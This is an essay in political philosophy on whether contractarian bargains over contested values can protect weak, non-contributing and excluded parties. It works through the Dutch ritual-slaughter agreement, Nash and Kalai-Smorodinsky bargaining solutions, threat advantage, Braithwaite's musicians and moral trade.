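# Can negotiated agreements over contested values protect the powerless?

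## What the question asks and who counts as powerless

Contractarianism is the view that the agreement of self-interested people justifies moral or political rules. On this view, a rule has authority over people because each of them does better with it than without it, and so would accept it. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and philosophers and economists revived it in the second half of the twentieth. Much of its appeal is that people who disagree about God, or about what makes a life good, can still see that they would gain from common rules. The standing objection is that the terms of any such agreement depend on the power of those who make it, so people with little to offer get little, and people with nothing to offer or withhold get nothing.

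The Netherlands has argued about a rule of this kind for fifteen years. Dutch law requires slaughterers to stun animals before killing them, but exempts Jewish and Muslim slaughter, which traditionally requires the animal to be conscious. In June 2011 the lower house of parliament passed a bill from the Party for the Animals to end the exemption. The country then had some 40,000 Jews and about a million Muslims, according to The Forward's *Dutch Parliament Bans Jewish, Muslim Ritual Animal Slaughter*, and the bill gave them a year to disprove the party's claim that stunning spares the animal pain. The chief rabbi, Binyomin Jacobs, said this was impossible because nobody can ask the animal afterwards.

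By December 2011 a majority of Dutch senators had objected to a proposed ban on slaughter without stunning, according to The Times of Israel's *Agreement will allow ritual slaughter in the Netherlands*. The government negotiated an agreement instead, and the Senate dropped the ban. The *Agreement on unstunned slaughtering in accordance with religious rites* (2012) has four parties: the responsible state secretary, the slaughterhouses' association, a Muslim liaison body and the umbrella organisation of Jewish communities. It requires the slaughterer to test within 40 seconds of the cut whether the animal has lost consciousness, and to stun it at once if it is still conscious when the time is up. Stunning at that point makes the meat neither kosher nor halal, according to JTA's *Dutch Senate scraps ban on kosher slaughter* (2012). Slaughterhouses pay for permanent supervision.

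The state and the religious bodies were able to agree without either having to change its views. JTA reported that Amsterdam's chief rabbi, Aryeh Ralbag, disliked the deal as government interference but accepted the process as kosher. The Party for the Animals, whose bill had started the dispute, did not sign.

The agreement provides for a review every three years, and any party may cancel at six weeks' notice if circumstances have changed enough. Circumstances have since changed. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case from Belgium, that a ban on slaughter without stunning does not violate religious freedom. In October 2026 the Dutch state secretary for animal welfare, Silvio Erkens, came out in favour of a ban and said more than 80 percent of the public supported one, according to Metro's *Erkens vindt het 'wrang' dat onverdoofd slachten nog mag* (2026). Later that month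 the Party for the Animals sent MPs a new bill against all non-stun methods, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Animal rights party renews bill to ban cruel slaughter methods*. The Council of State had already judged the proposal favourably, according to Joop's *PvdD probeert onverdoofd slachten opnieuw te verbieden*. Political philosophers use the term *modus vivendi* for a truce that each side keeps only because doing so serves its interests under the present balance of power. The Dutch agreement looks much like one, though a government might also keep it out of respect for religious freedom, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

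The agreement does protect the weak while it holds, because observant Jews and Muslims may keep a practice that a majority in the lower house had voted to forbid. But the protection is weaker than it looks. The state secretary promised only to "make efforts" to bring in the supporting legislation, including rules under which religious bodies would put forward their own slaughterhouses and slaughterers. The agreement sends disputes to arbitration at the ministry's expense but exempts those promises, so the communities could not seek arbitration over the part that only the state could deliver.

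An agreement may not last, and one that does may not protect the powerless. A generous settlement may collapse within a year, and even a treaty that lasts a century may humiliate the conquered people who keep it.

### The parts of a contractarian argument

A contractarian starts by describing people who have no agreement. Hobbes called this condition the state of nature, and bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. A plainer word is *fallback*, which means what a party gets if the talks fail. In 2012 the Dutch religious communities' fallback was whatever the Senate would have done with the bill. In 2026 it is probably a ban softened by imports, which Erkens told the Dutch public the country cannot stop.

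The fallback matters because people agree only to improve on it. Suppose two farmers can earn 40 and 10 on their own, but 100 together if they follow a common rule about water. The agreement yields 50 more than their combined fallbacks, and that extra 50 is the *surplus*. How they divide it depends on *bargaining power*, which is whatever lets a party obtain better terms, such as a good fallback, credible threats, patience or control of the agenda. John Rawls, the American philosopher who did most to revive social contract theory, used the term *threat advantage* for the gain a party makes because failure to agree would hurt it less than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* quotes his 1958 verdict that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness".

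If the alternative to agreement is bad enough, almost any rule can become acceptable. Hobbes thought life without government so dreadful that people would rationally give a sovereign their right to judge disputes and to defend themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* observes that an argument of this form can legitimise totalitarian rule.

Contractarians assume that the parties are rational in a narrow sense (they choose the means that best satisfy their own preferences) and care little for one another. They assume this in order to answer someone who asks why anyone should be moral, since an argument that worked only on kind-hearted people would not answer that person. Susan Dimock gives another reason, which directly concerns the weak. If the bargain takes account of affection, others can exploit that affection, and women in most cultures grow up learning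 to put other people's well-being before their own. Donald Hubin objects that real people do care about others, so they may refuse to keep a bargain that suits only people who do not.

The last part is the agreement. The contractarian justifies a rule by arguing that each person, reasoning from his or her own concerns, would accept it, rather than by appealing to divine law or some truth about the human good. Almost all modern versions imagine this agreement rather than look for a historical one. The theorist specifies some choosers and a setting, works out which rules they would pick, and concludes that real people have reason to comply to the extent that they share the choosers' reasons. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, because nobody made it. The usual reply is that the imagined agreement tests what reasons people have and doesn't create an obligation.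 That seems a fair answer, but it makes the choice of choosers very important. If none of them resembles a severely disabled person, for example, the test cannot pick up that person's reasons.

*Contractualism* is different from contractarianism, despite the similar name. Contractarians, among them Hobbes, the philosopher David Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan, start from self-interest and whatever inequalities of power the theory lets the parties bring with them. Contractualists start from people who regard one another as equals and want to justify their conduct to each other. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rawls reaches equality differently, by having people choose principles without knowing who they will be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the two views differ in motive,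 since a contractarian wants to justify himself to others only because it helps get them to do what serves his interests, whereas a contractualist wants to do so for its own sake.

The contractualist assumes that the weak have equal standing, while the contractarian has to derive it from the agreement. A powerful person who does not care about justifying himself to the weak may ignore Scanlon's test. The contractarian can still give that person a reason to agree, but if he also requires a fair starting point, he relies on a moral rule that no agreement produced, and it becomes unclear what the agreement contributes. If he leaves the requirement out, threat advantage may decide everything. Much of the technical literature is an attempt to solve this dilemma.

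### Conflicts of value and conflicts of interest

The simplest case for a contractarian is a conflict of interests. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a paper in the sociology of conflict, defines this as a difference between two parties' preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource. The Dutch dispute fits that definition badly, unlike the farmers' conflict over water.

Juha Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, distinguishes two kinds of conflict by whether a party's position is one that everybody ought to accept. In an example of the first kind, where it is not, two women can meet only on Sunday mornings, when one wants to go to church and the other to visit her sick mother. Each can press her own commitment without thinking that the other ought to share it. People who disagree about abortion or euthanasia may respect their opponents, but each must think the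 others mistaken, and someone who did not would seem unsure of the view or not to care much about it. For Räikkä, neither strength of feeling nor the presence of facts explains the difference, since a person can be desperately attached to a house and a seller may well believe that her price is the correct one.

The two sides in the Netherlands differ somewhat under this test. Someone who thinks it is wrong to cut a conscious animal's throat thinks it is wrong for everyone. An observant Jew or Muslim need not think that everyone should eat kosher or halal meat, and in that respect resembles the woman who wants to go to church. But the religious communities also make a claim of principle, that the state should leave room for their practice.

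A contractarian would expect to settle such a conflict without deciding who is right, because the parties have to agree only on what to do and can still disagree about why. Räikkä's example is a pair of doctors who favour different medicines that the patient cannot take together. They give one for three days and then the other for at least six. Each still believes that the other is wrong, and if either had persuaded the other, there would have been nothing to compromise about. Räikkä argues that people usually make such concessions because they expect to gain on balance, and the gain can be a moral one. For example, an official who objects to slaughter without stunning may still prefer that it be done with a 40-second limit, a sharper knife and proper restraint.

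The text of the Dutch agreement follows this pattern closely. Its preamble includes both the right to profess a religion and the improvement of animal welfare, and ranks neither above the other. A scientific committee considers questions of fact, such as where to make the cut so that the animal loses consciousness soonest, and the parties jointly choose what to ask it.

Negotiating over contested values raises two difficulties. The first is that some people hold *non-negotiable values*, which they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. *Reframing sacred values*, a study of political negotiation, found that offering material benefits for such a value makes settlement harder, because people take the offer as an insult. The second difficulty is less obvious and probably worse for the powerless. Gerald Gaus argued that people with really different values will agree that several possible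 contracts are better than none, but will rank those contracts differently. Their shared reasons narrow the options without settling which one to choose, and bargaining power is the obvious candidate for what settles it. Räikkä himself grants that compromises between strong and weak are often unfair. Setting aside the question of who is right may therefore leave the decision to whoever is stronger.

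### Three kinds of powerless people

"The powerless" covers people in quite different predicaments.

A *weak party* takes part in the negotiation but has a poor fallback and little to threaten with. The Jewish and Muslim organisations that signed in 2012 are an example. They won something, but they were negotiating with a state whose lower house had already voted against them.

A *non-contributor* is someone whose inclusion leaves the others worse off on balance and who cannot harm them. A person with a disability so severe that she will always need more from others than she can give back has no place in the bargain, because the others neither gain from her consent nor lose from her refusal. Peter Vanderschraaf, who defends justice as mutual advantage, uses a slightly wider category of people "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative surplus" (quoted in Sugden, *Hume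 and Vanderschraaf*). Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, treats the complaint that such people get nothing as separate from the one about unequal bargaining power. He also cites Peter Vallentyne's summary of Gauthier, on whose view children, animals, the severely disabled and future generations are not parties, since they offer others no benefit beyond what those others can obtain unilaterally. People can take what a cow supplies, for example, without its agreement. The animals in the Dutch case got their 40 seconds because some humans cared about them.

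An *excluded party* is affected by an agreement but has no part in making it, whether or not it could contribute. The Council for Ritual Slaughter, a small strictly Orthodox Jewish group, was in this position in 2012. It was able to negotiate, but according to The Times of Israel it was not involved in signing the covenant, and the umbrella organisation represented the Jewish community.

Remedies for one kind of powerlessness do not easily carry over to another. A constitutional right to religious slaughter would improve a weak party's fallback, so that party could hold out for better terms. A place in the negotiations would have helped the Council for Ritual Slaughter, but it does little for a non-contributor, who has nothing to withhold, and it does not help a weak party that already has one.

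A *floor*, a minimum that each person gets before the parties bargain over the rest, would help the non-contributor most. But someone needs a reason to grant it, and mutual advantage does not obviously provide one. A floor also would not help a group whose complaint is that nobody consulted it.

Contractarians do have a good argument against some exclusions. Excluding people who could both benefit from cooperation and benefit others wastes a surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism uses this argument to conclude that agreements among whites or among men to exclude everyone else are irrational by the contractarian's own standard. But the argument depends entirely on what the excluded can contribute, so it gives no reason to include people who can't contribute. Lawrence Becker has tried to shrink that group by pointing out that many disabled people already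 contribute and that others could with accommodation or rehabilitation, which society would then benefit from providing. His argument still doesn't cover people whose care will always take more than they can give back.

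## How bargaining power sets the terms

Of the two farmers, A earns 40 alone and B earns 10. Under a common rule about water they earn 100 together, which they still have to divide. Both gain from any split that gives A more than 40 and B more than 10, so mutual advantage allows 45 for A and 55 for B, but also 85 for A and 15 for B. Bargaining theorists try to work out which split the farmers will reach, and their work shows fairly precisely how power shapes an agreement.

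### The Nash solution

The standard answer comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. He imagined two people who are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He measured their interests in utility, a number that reflects how a person chooses between gambles. If Ann does not mind whether she gets a knife for certain or tosses a coin for a bicycle, the knife is worth half as much to her as the bicycle. Utility in this sense has no natural unit, so we cannot use it to tell whether Ann wants the bicycle more than Bill does.

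Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, presents them as four axioms:

- The parties do not settle on an outcome if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other (Pareto optimality).
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount (symmetry).
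- A change in the unit or zero point of one person's utility scale makes no difference to the outcome (scale invariance).
- If the parties would choose an outcome from a wide range of options, they also choose it from any narrower range that still includes it (contraction independence).

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the outcome that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

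where u is the utility a party gets from the agreement and d is that party's fallback. This is the Nash solution.

The proof starts by rescaling the two utilities so that the outcome with the highest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No other outcome can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that outcome with (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The proof then widens the range of options to a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. The parties choose (1, 1) from the square by symmetry and Pareto optimality, so they also choose it from the original range by contraction independence.

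Suppose each farmer values every extra unit as much as the one before. If A gets x, B gets 100 − x, and the product of their gains is (x − 40) × (90 − x). This is zero when x is 40 or 90 and greatest halfway between, at 65. So A gets 65 and B gets 35. Each gains 25, half of the surplus of 50.

In a linear case like this one, A's share is half the total plus half the difference between her fallback and B's. Each unit A adds to her fallback therefore raises her share by half a unit and lowers B's by the same amount. Here, A ends up with nearly twice as much as B, although neither can produce any of the surplus alone.

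The equal gains of 25 do not show that the split is fair, because Nash introduced the symmetry condition to express equal bargaining skill, not equal moral standing. Scale invariance also prevents the solution from taking need into account. If B is hungry and each unit does him twice as much good as it does A, the split is still 65 and 35. A rule that compared their utilities could leave B better or worse off. The egalitarian rule, which equalises the parties' gains in utility, would give him only 26.7 units, because he needs fewer of them to gain as much as A. A utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of their utilities, would give him 60, the most A would agree to.

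### Threats

In Nash's 1950 model, either person can refuse to cooperate, but neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can make threats.

Suppose A could spend 5 units to dig a ditch that would drain B's land and leave him 25 units worse off. If the talks failed and she dug it, A would have 35 and B would have minus 15. The agreement is still worth 100, so the surplus over these new fallbacks is 80. Each of them gains 40, and the split becomes 75 and 25. A has taken 10 units from B without digging the ditch.

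B takes home less than he did before A threatened him, but his gain from the agreement, measured against his fallback, has risen from 25 to 40. Anyone who judges an agreement by how much each party gains from it would have to count the change as an improvement for B.

In the linear case, a party gains by making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the party making it. A gains even if she has to spend the 5 units beforehand to show that she is serious. She would then get 77.5, or 72.5 after paying for the work, and B would get 22.5. If B could make the same threat at the same cost, the two threats would cancel out and the split would return to 65 and 35. But B has only 10 units to live on and may not be able to spend 5 on a ditch.

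The Dutch lower house's 2011 vote changed the religious communities' fallback in this way, whatever its members intended. An agreement that would have looked like a loss to those communities a year earlier now looked like a gain.

Nash's game of 1953 has two stages. Each party first chooses a threat and commits to it. Then, knowing both threats, each states how much it demands. If the two demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for, and otherwise both carry out their threats. Since the threats determine the fallbacks, each party chooses its threat with the final split in mind. In the linear case, A wants to maximize the difference between her fallback and B's, and B wants to minimize it, so their interests conflict completely at this stage even though they are about to cooperate.

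In the second stage, many pairs of demands are stable. If A demands 70 and B demands 30, neither can do better by changing its demand alone, but the same is true of 60 and 40 or of 85 and 15. To select one pair, Nash made it slightly uncertain whether two demands would prove compatible, then let the uncertainty shrink towards zero. He used what *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes as a smoothing function, though he gave no explicit example of one. Under this uncertainty, a party that asks for a little more also takes a greater risk of losing its whole gain over the fallback. The two parties are equally tempted to ask for more at the point where the product of their gains is greatest.

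A more serious difficulty is that A may not want to carry out her threat. Once the talks have failed, the ditch leaves her 5 units worse off and brings her no benefit, so a rational B might not believe the threat. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that threats are binding. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, show that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other indefinitely and can write contracts. That seems plausible for neighbours, since someone who backs down this year will find it harder to frighten anyone next year, but less plausible for strangers who meet only once.

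A party can also bind itself to a demand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied tactics in cases ranging from wage negotiations to taking the right of way from a taxi. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Schelling showed that people can influence their opponents by limiting their own options, and that even irrationality can sometimes be an advantage. A weak party can use this tactic. If B signs a contract to pay a stranger 100 units if he accepts less than 45, A does better to take 55 than to fall back to 40. But A can sign such a contract too, and she may do so first. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, they reach no deal, leaving A with 40 and B with 10.

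### Would a different rule help the weak?

One might hope that a rule other than the Nash solution would protect B. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best-known alternative. Their rule finds the most each party could gain without pushing the other below its fallback, then gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum gain.

This does not change the farmers' shares. B would refuse less than 10 and A would refuse less than 40, so A could get at most 90 and B at most 60. Each could therefore gain at most 50 over their minimum. Each receives half of that gain, so A again gets 65 and B gets 35.

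David Gauthier's rule for a rational bargain, *minimax relative concession*, gives the same result. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and the rule makes the largest such concession as small as possible. With two parties this amounts to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, since a party that receives half of its possible gain has conceded the other half, as A and B each do here. All these rules therefore give the farmers the same terms, which depend on their fallbacks.

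The rules still give the same split under the threat of the ditch, as long as B could in principle pay A out of savings or future earnings. If the 100 units are all there is to divide, A cannot get more than 100, however badly off she could make B. Her greatest possible gain is then 65 while B's is 80, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A about 71 and B about 29, instead of 75 and 25. B is still worse off than he would be without the threat.

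The rules differ more when one party cannot benefit beyond a certain point. Let both fallbacks be 0 and the total 100, and let B have no use for more than 50. The Nash solution is 50 each, the same as without the cap, because the cap still allows that split. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, because A could have gained 100 and B only 50. Under this rule, someone whose prospects are already poor, perhaps because a law limits how much land he may own, receives less for that reason.

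But the Nash solution can also produce odd results. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence, and a variation on the farmers example shows why. Suppose that the fallbacks are 0 and that the farmers can have 75 each, or 100 for one and nothing for the other, or any mixture of these. The Nash solution gives them 75 each. A new technique then makes it possible for A to have 100 while B has 70. For any amount A receives, B could now have at least as much as before, yet the Nash solution moves to 100 and 70, so B loses 5 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 77.

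So neither rule is reliably better for the weak than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them and Kalai's proportional solution against half a dozen attractive conditions and finds that each rule violates at least one. A theorist who picks a rule has therefore already made some moral judgments about what matters in a social contract. But all three rules measure gains from the fallback, so a contractarian who wants to help B will achieve more by examining B's fallback than by seeking a better formula.

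### Patience, risk and poverty

The example so far assumes that the farmers bargain equally well. If they do not, theorists can drop the symmetry axiom and raise each party's gain to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. With exponents of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B and the original fallbacks, A receives 70 percent of the surplus, and the final split is 75 and 25. The threat of the ditch produced the same split, so someone who saw only the agreement could not tell whether B had been threatened or simply had less bargaining power.

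Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model offers an explanation for the weights. One party proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, it makes the next proposal, and they take turns until somebody accepts. Delay hurts both parties because each would rather have its share now than later.

Suppose the farmers are bargaining over their surplus of 50. For A, a unit next month is worth 0.95 of a unit today, and for B it is worth 0.90. When A proposes, she has to offer B only as much as he would get by refusing and proposing himself a month later. Let a be the fraction that A keeps when she proposes and b the fraction that B keeps when he proposes. Then

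1 − a = 0.90 × b and 1 − b = 0.95 × a,

and so a is about 0.69. A takes 34.5 of the surplus and ends with 74.5, while B ends with 25.5. If B makes the first proposal he does slightly better, at 27.2. Either way they agree in the first round. B never actually waits for anything, but he loses because both of them know that waiting would hurt him more.

If the two bargainers are equally patient and the delay between offers becomes very short, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Kıbrıs credits this result to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. The result gives the Nash solution a basis in how people might haggle, as well as in axioms.

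In the model, it also matters when a party receives its fallback. If A goes on earning 40 and B goes on earning 10 while they talk, they have only the surplus to divide, and A benefits from her better farm. But if neither earns anything during the talks, and A can have her 40 only by leaving for good, equally patient farmers would split the 100 roughly in half. A gains nothing by threatening to leave for 40, since B knows that A can get about 50 by staying. By the same reasoning, strike pay may matter more to a striking worker than the option of another job that pays less than the likely settlement.

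Fear of risk has a similar effect. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff the candidate will keep on European goods. If neither minds risk, the Nash solution is a tariff of 0.5, halfway between what the two sides want. If the candidate is more cautious, so that its utility rises with the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to about 0.33. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule it falls to 0.38. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under either rule a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

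If B is cautious in the same way about his gain over the fallback, a certain gain of 12.5 units is as good to him as an even chance of gaining 50. The Nash solution then gives A 73.3 and B 26.7. B has the same land and fallback as before, but he gets less because pressing for more risks the whole agreement, and that risk weighs more heavily on him.

None of these results is about poverty, but poverty would tend to make both problems worse. When people live close to what they need to survive, losing a unit hurts them much more than gaining one helps, which is what it means to be risk-averse. If the talks broke down, A might lose a holiday and B his winter stores. Waiting is also often expensive for poor people. If B has rent to pay and can borrow only at 30 percent while A has savings in the bank, each month of delay costs B more than A. That makes B impatient to settle, however calm he is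 by temperament.

The tendency has exceptions. Someone who will lose his farm unless he gets 40 has little reason to accept a certain 35, and may well prefer an even chance of 45. Such desperation can help in a negotiation if the other side believes it. A cautious party can also pretend to be bolder than it is. Kıbrıs explains that under the Nash rule, each party does best to declare the least risk-averse version of its preferences. But the poorest parties, who most need to bluff, find it hardest because the other side can usually see how poor they are.

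B's poverty may therefore put him at a disadvantage in several ways. It gives him a bad fallback, makes delay and failure more frightening, and leaves him without the means to make a credible threat. A floor would help with all of these at once, which is part of its appeal.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Philosophers began to argue about threat advantage because of two imaginary musicians. Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, introduced them in his inaugural lecture of December 1954, which appeared as a short book in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. They live in adjoining flats and have to decide who may play when. Their utilities for an evening, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, are these:

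| Evening | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

In Braithwaite's example, Luke and Matthew each most want to play music alone. Luke hates it when both play at once, but Matthew prefers that to silence. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they failed to agree. This gives Matthew a threat advantage, because disagreement leads to Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's.

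Braithwaite needed a way to compare the two men's utilities, and Suppes (1958) explains the one he proposed in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Each man has a cautious strategy, which secures him the best guaranteed result, and another that limits what the other man can get. Braithwaite assumed that each would gain equally by switching from the first strategy to the second while the other man stayed cautious. On the figures in the table, one unit for Matthew then counts as 1.2 units for Luke. Braithwaite looked for the arrangement that makes both as well off as possible while preserving Matthew's lead in the fallback. Under that arrangement, Luke plays on 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew on 26.

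The other rules also favour Matthew, but to very different degrees. From the same fallback, Gauthier's rule gives Luke 4 evenings in 11, or about 36 percent, which is close to Braithwaite's 40 percent. The Nash solution gives him only 1 evening in 14, or about 7 percent. The choice of rule matters a great deal here because the musicians cannot transfer utility to each other one for one, as the farmers can. The fallback matters too. If the house rule were silence until the neighbours agreed, Luke's share under the Nash solution would rise to 31 percent.

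Suppes admired Braithwaite's book but doubted its common unit. Braithwaite defended the unit mostly with intricate geometry, and Suppes could not see why two musicians, or the parties to any real arbitration, would accept or reject advice on geometrical grounds.

Rawls made a more basic objection. Matthew gets more evenings because he can stand the noise better, and Rawls could not see why that should entitle him to anything. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives a more extreme version of the example, in which Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke plays. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, so Luke has nothing to offer him, and the method lets Matthew drum whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that this result was wrong and that the method lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

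I find it hard to disagree with him about the drummer.

 

The usual defence is that a bargaining solution was never meant to define justice. Nash described his solution as the amount of satisfaction each person should expect from the situation. Kıbrıs notes that any such rule can be read either as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do or as a settlement recommended to them, as an arbitrator would recommend one. The threat advantage belongs in the calculation on either reading, because a forecast or advice to B that ignored the ditch would be wrong. A lawyer may sensibly tell a family to pay a ransom without thinking that the kidnapper deserves the money.

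This more or less works for Nash, although he too wrote of "fair bargains". It works less well for Braithwaite. According to Suppes, Braithwaite wanted to resolve the musicians' problem justly and to give a rational reconstruction of fair play. Rawls was therefore answering the claim Braithwaite had actually made. Experiments can help settle whether ordinary people regard such splits as fair.

This defence does not help a contractarian who wants the bargain to justify its terms. If the 75–25 split is only a forecast, B can accept it and still ask why he owes A his compliance once he can get away with breaking the rule. If the split is only advice, it covers how B should respond to A's power, but not whether A should have that power. The contractarian must either add that the fallbacks were acceptable to begin with or adjust them before the bargaining starts.

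Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face a pure form of this problem when they imagine a bargain between the moral theories that one undecided person finds credible. Theories do not really negotiate, so no fact about the world settles what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possible fallbacks, which are the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery over which theory decides, and doing nothing. They say the task is to select whichever fallback gives satisfactory results. There is a fact about what each farmer would earn alone, but the contractarian still has to decide whether to use it. If both fallbacks are set at zero, the farmers get 50 each. If they are set at what each farmer can earn alone, B gets 35, or 25 if A may count her ditch.

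## Whether people can compromise on values they call non-negotiable

The two farmers want the same thing, so whatever one gains, the other loses. People with different values often have more room to compromise, because they usually disagree about several questions at once and seldom rank them in the same order of importance. Each side can then concede on the questions it cares less about.

### Giving way on what matters less

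Suppose now that A and B are two movements in one country that disagree about two issues, such as what schools should teach about religion (X) and whether shops may open on the day of rest (Y). Each movement scores getting its way on both issues as 100 and losing both as 0. A values X at 80 and Y at 20, while B values X at 30 and Y at 70.

If they fight, each side has an equal chance of winning and imposing its will on both issues, so each has a fallback of 50, its expected payoff. If they agree to give X to A and Y to B, A gets 80 and B gets 70, much more than either would expect from fighting. This agreement is the Nash solution, the outcome with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

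Both sides gain because they rank X and Y differently. If B also valued X at 80 and Y at 20, the same exchange would give B only 20, and B would rather fight. Any agreement would then give the two sides a total of 100, so both could gain only by avoiding the losses from a fight.

If A instead has a 90 percent chance of imposing its will, the fallbacks become 90 and 10, and A will no longer settle for X alone, which is worth only 80 to it. If q is A's chance of getting its way on Y as well, A gains 20q − 10 over its fallback and B gains 60 − 70q. The product of these gains is greatest when q is about 0.68, which leaves A with about 93.6 and B with 22.5. Movements that dislike drawing lots could get much the same result by letting B have its way on Y in about a third of the country's districts.

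Under the Nash solution, B keeps all of Y until A's chance of winning passes about 69 percent, so milder inequality does less harm than one might expect. Above that point, B's share of Y shrinks as A's chance rises, and B gets none of it if A is certain to win. A can then get its full 100 without B's consent, so B has nothing A wants and they make no deal. A would lose only 20 by conceding Y, but would have to do it out of kindness or a sense of justice.

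One disputed question can also contain several smaller ones. Brian Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end most suffering in the wild even if most habitats disappear. They are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner enforce its values everywhere. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if their odds of winning are equal, each has an expected value of 50.

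But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species than the number of insects, and more about large animals than termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. If the ecologists consider this outcome 60 percent as good as complete victory, each side gets 60 percent of what it wants for certain, instead of an even chance of getting everything.

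Tomasik also considers an 80 percent chance of victory for the ecologists. On his illustrative curve of possible compromises, the Nash solution then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. At even odds, it would give them about 63 and 61. The animals suffer just as much and are non-contributors in both cases, so what happens to them depends on how likely their human allies are to win.

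Tomasik acknowledges that compromise bargains are "necessarily weighted by power", and that there seems no way around it even if we dislike it. In another of his examples, a farmer believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves. Tomasik argues that a compromise with him would still go more than 99 percent against slavery, because its opponents are now so much stronger. But in a country that slaveholders controlled, the same method would have given them most of what they wanted, an outcome the philosopher Avishai Margalit would call a rotten compromise.

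### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes similar exchanges between individuals. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the world's poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for the other's cause, and both think the world is better as a result.

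Even people with opposite views on a question can trade over it. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both support.

They can make the deal even if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. Suppose each thinks its own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two opposed gifts as together worth $500 to its own side. Ord calculates that both should still prefer the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

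Moral trade happens, though the clearest cases are small. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for the Democrat, while a Democrat in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled the practice legal. The website Repledge planned to match opposing donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before matching any.

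Ord thinks a lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria can ask Paul whether he has eaten meat, but neither can be sure he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might also start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, which is close to the farmer's threat to dig a ditch. Ord expects people to stop offering such trades wherever they clearly do more harm than good.

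Moral trade may benefit those who have nothing to exchange. The poor gain from Victoria's donations and animals gain from Paul's diet, but both depend on other people's concern, as the animals in the Dutch case do. Ord acknowledges that a trade can also make things worse in the view of people outside it.

### Values with absolute priority

All these deals depend on each party being willing to accept less of one thing for more of another. Some people say they hold a value they would not trade in this way.

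Ordinary utilities cannot represent a value of this kind. A woman might refuse to give up a shrine for any amount of money, but otherwise prefer having money to not having it. She would most like to keep the shrine and receive $1,000, then to keep the shrine without the money, and last to lose the shrine and receive $1,000. In Nash's theory, some gamble between the best and worst outcomes must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. But she would rather forgo the money than accept any such gamble, however small the risk to the shrine, so no number for the middle outcome fits her preferences.

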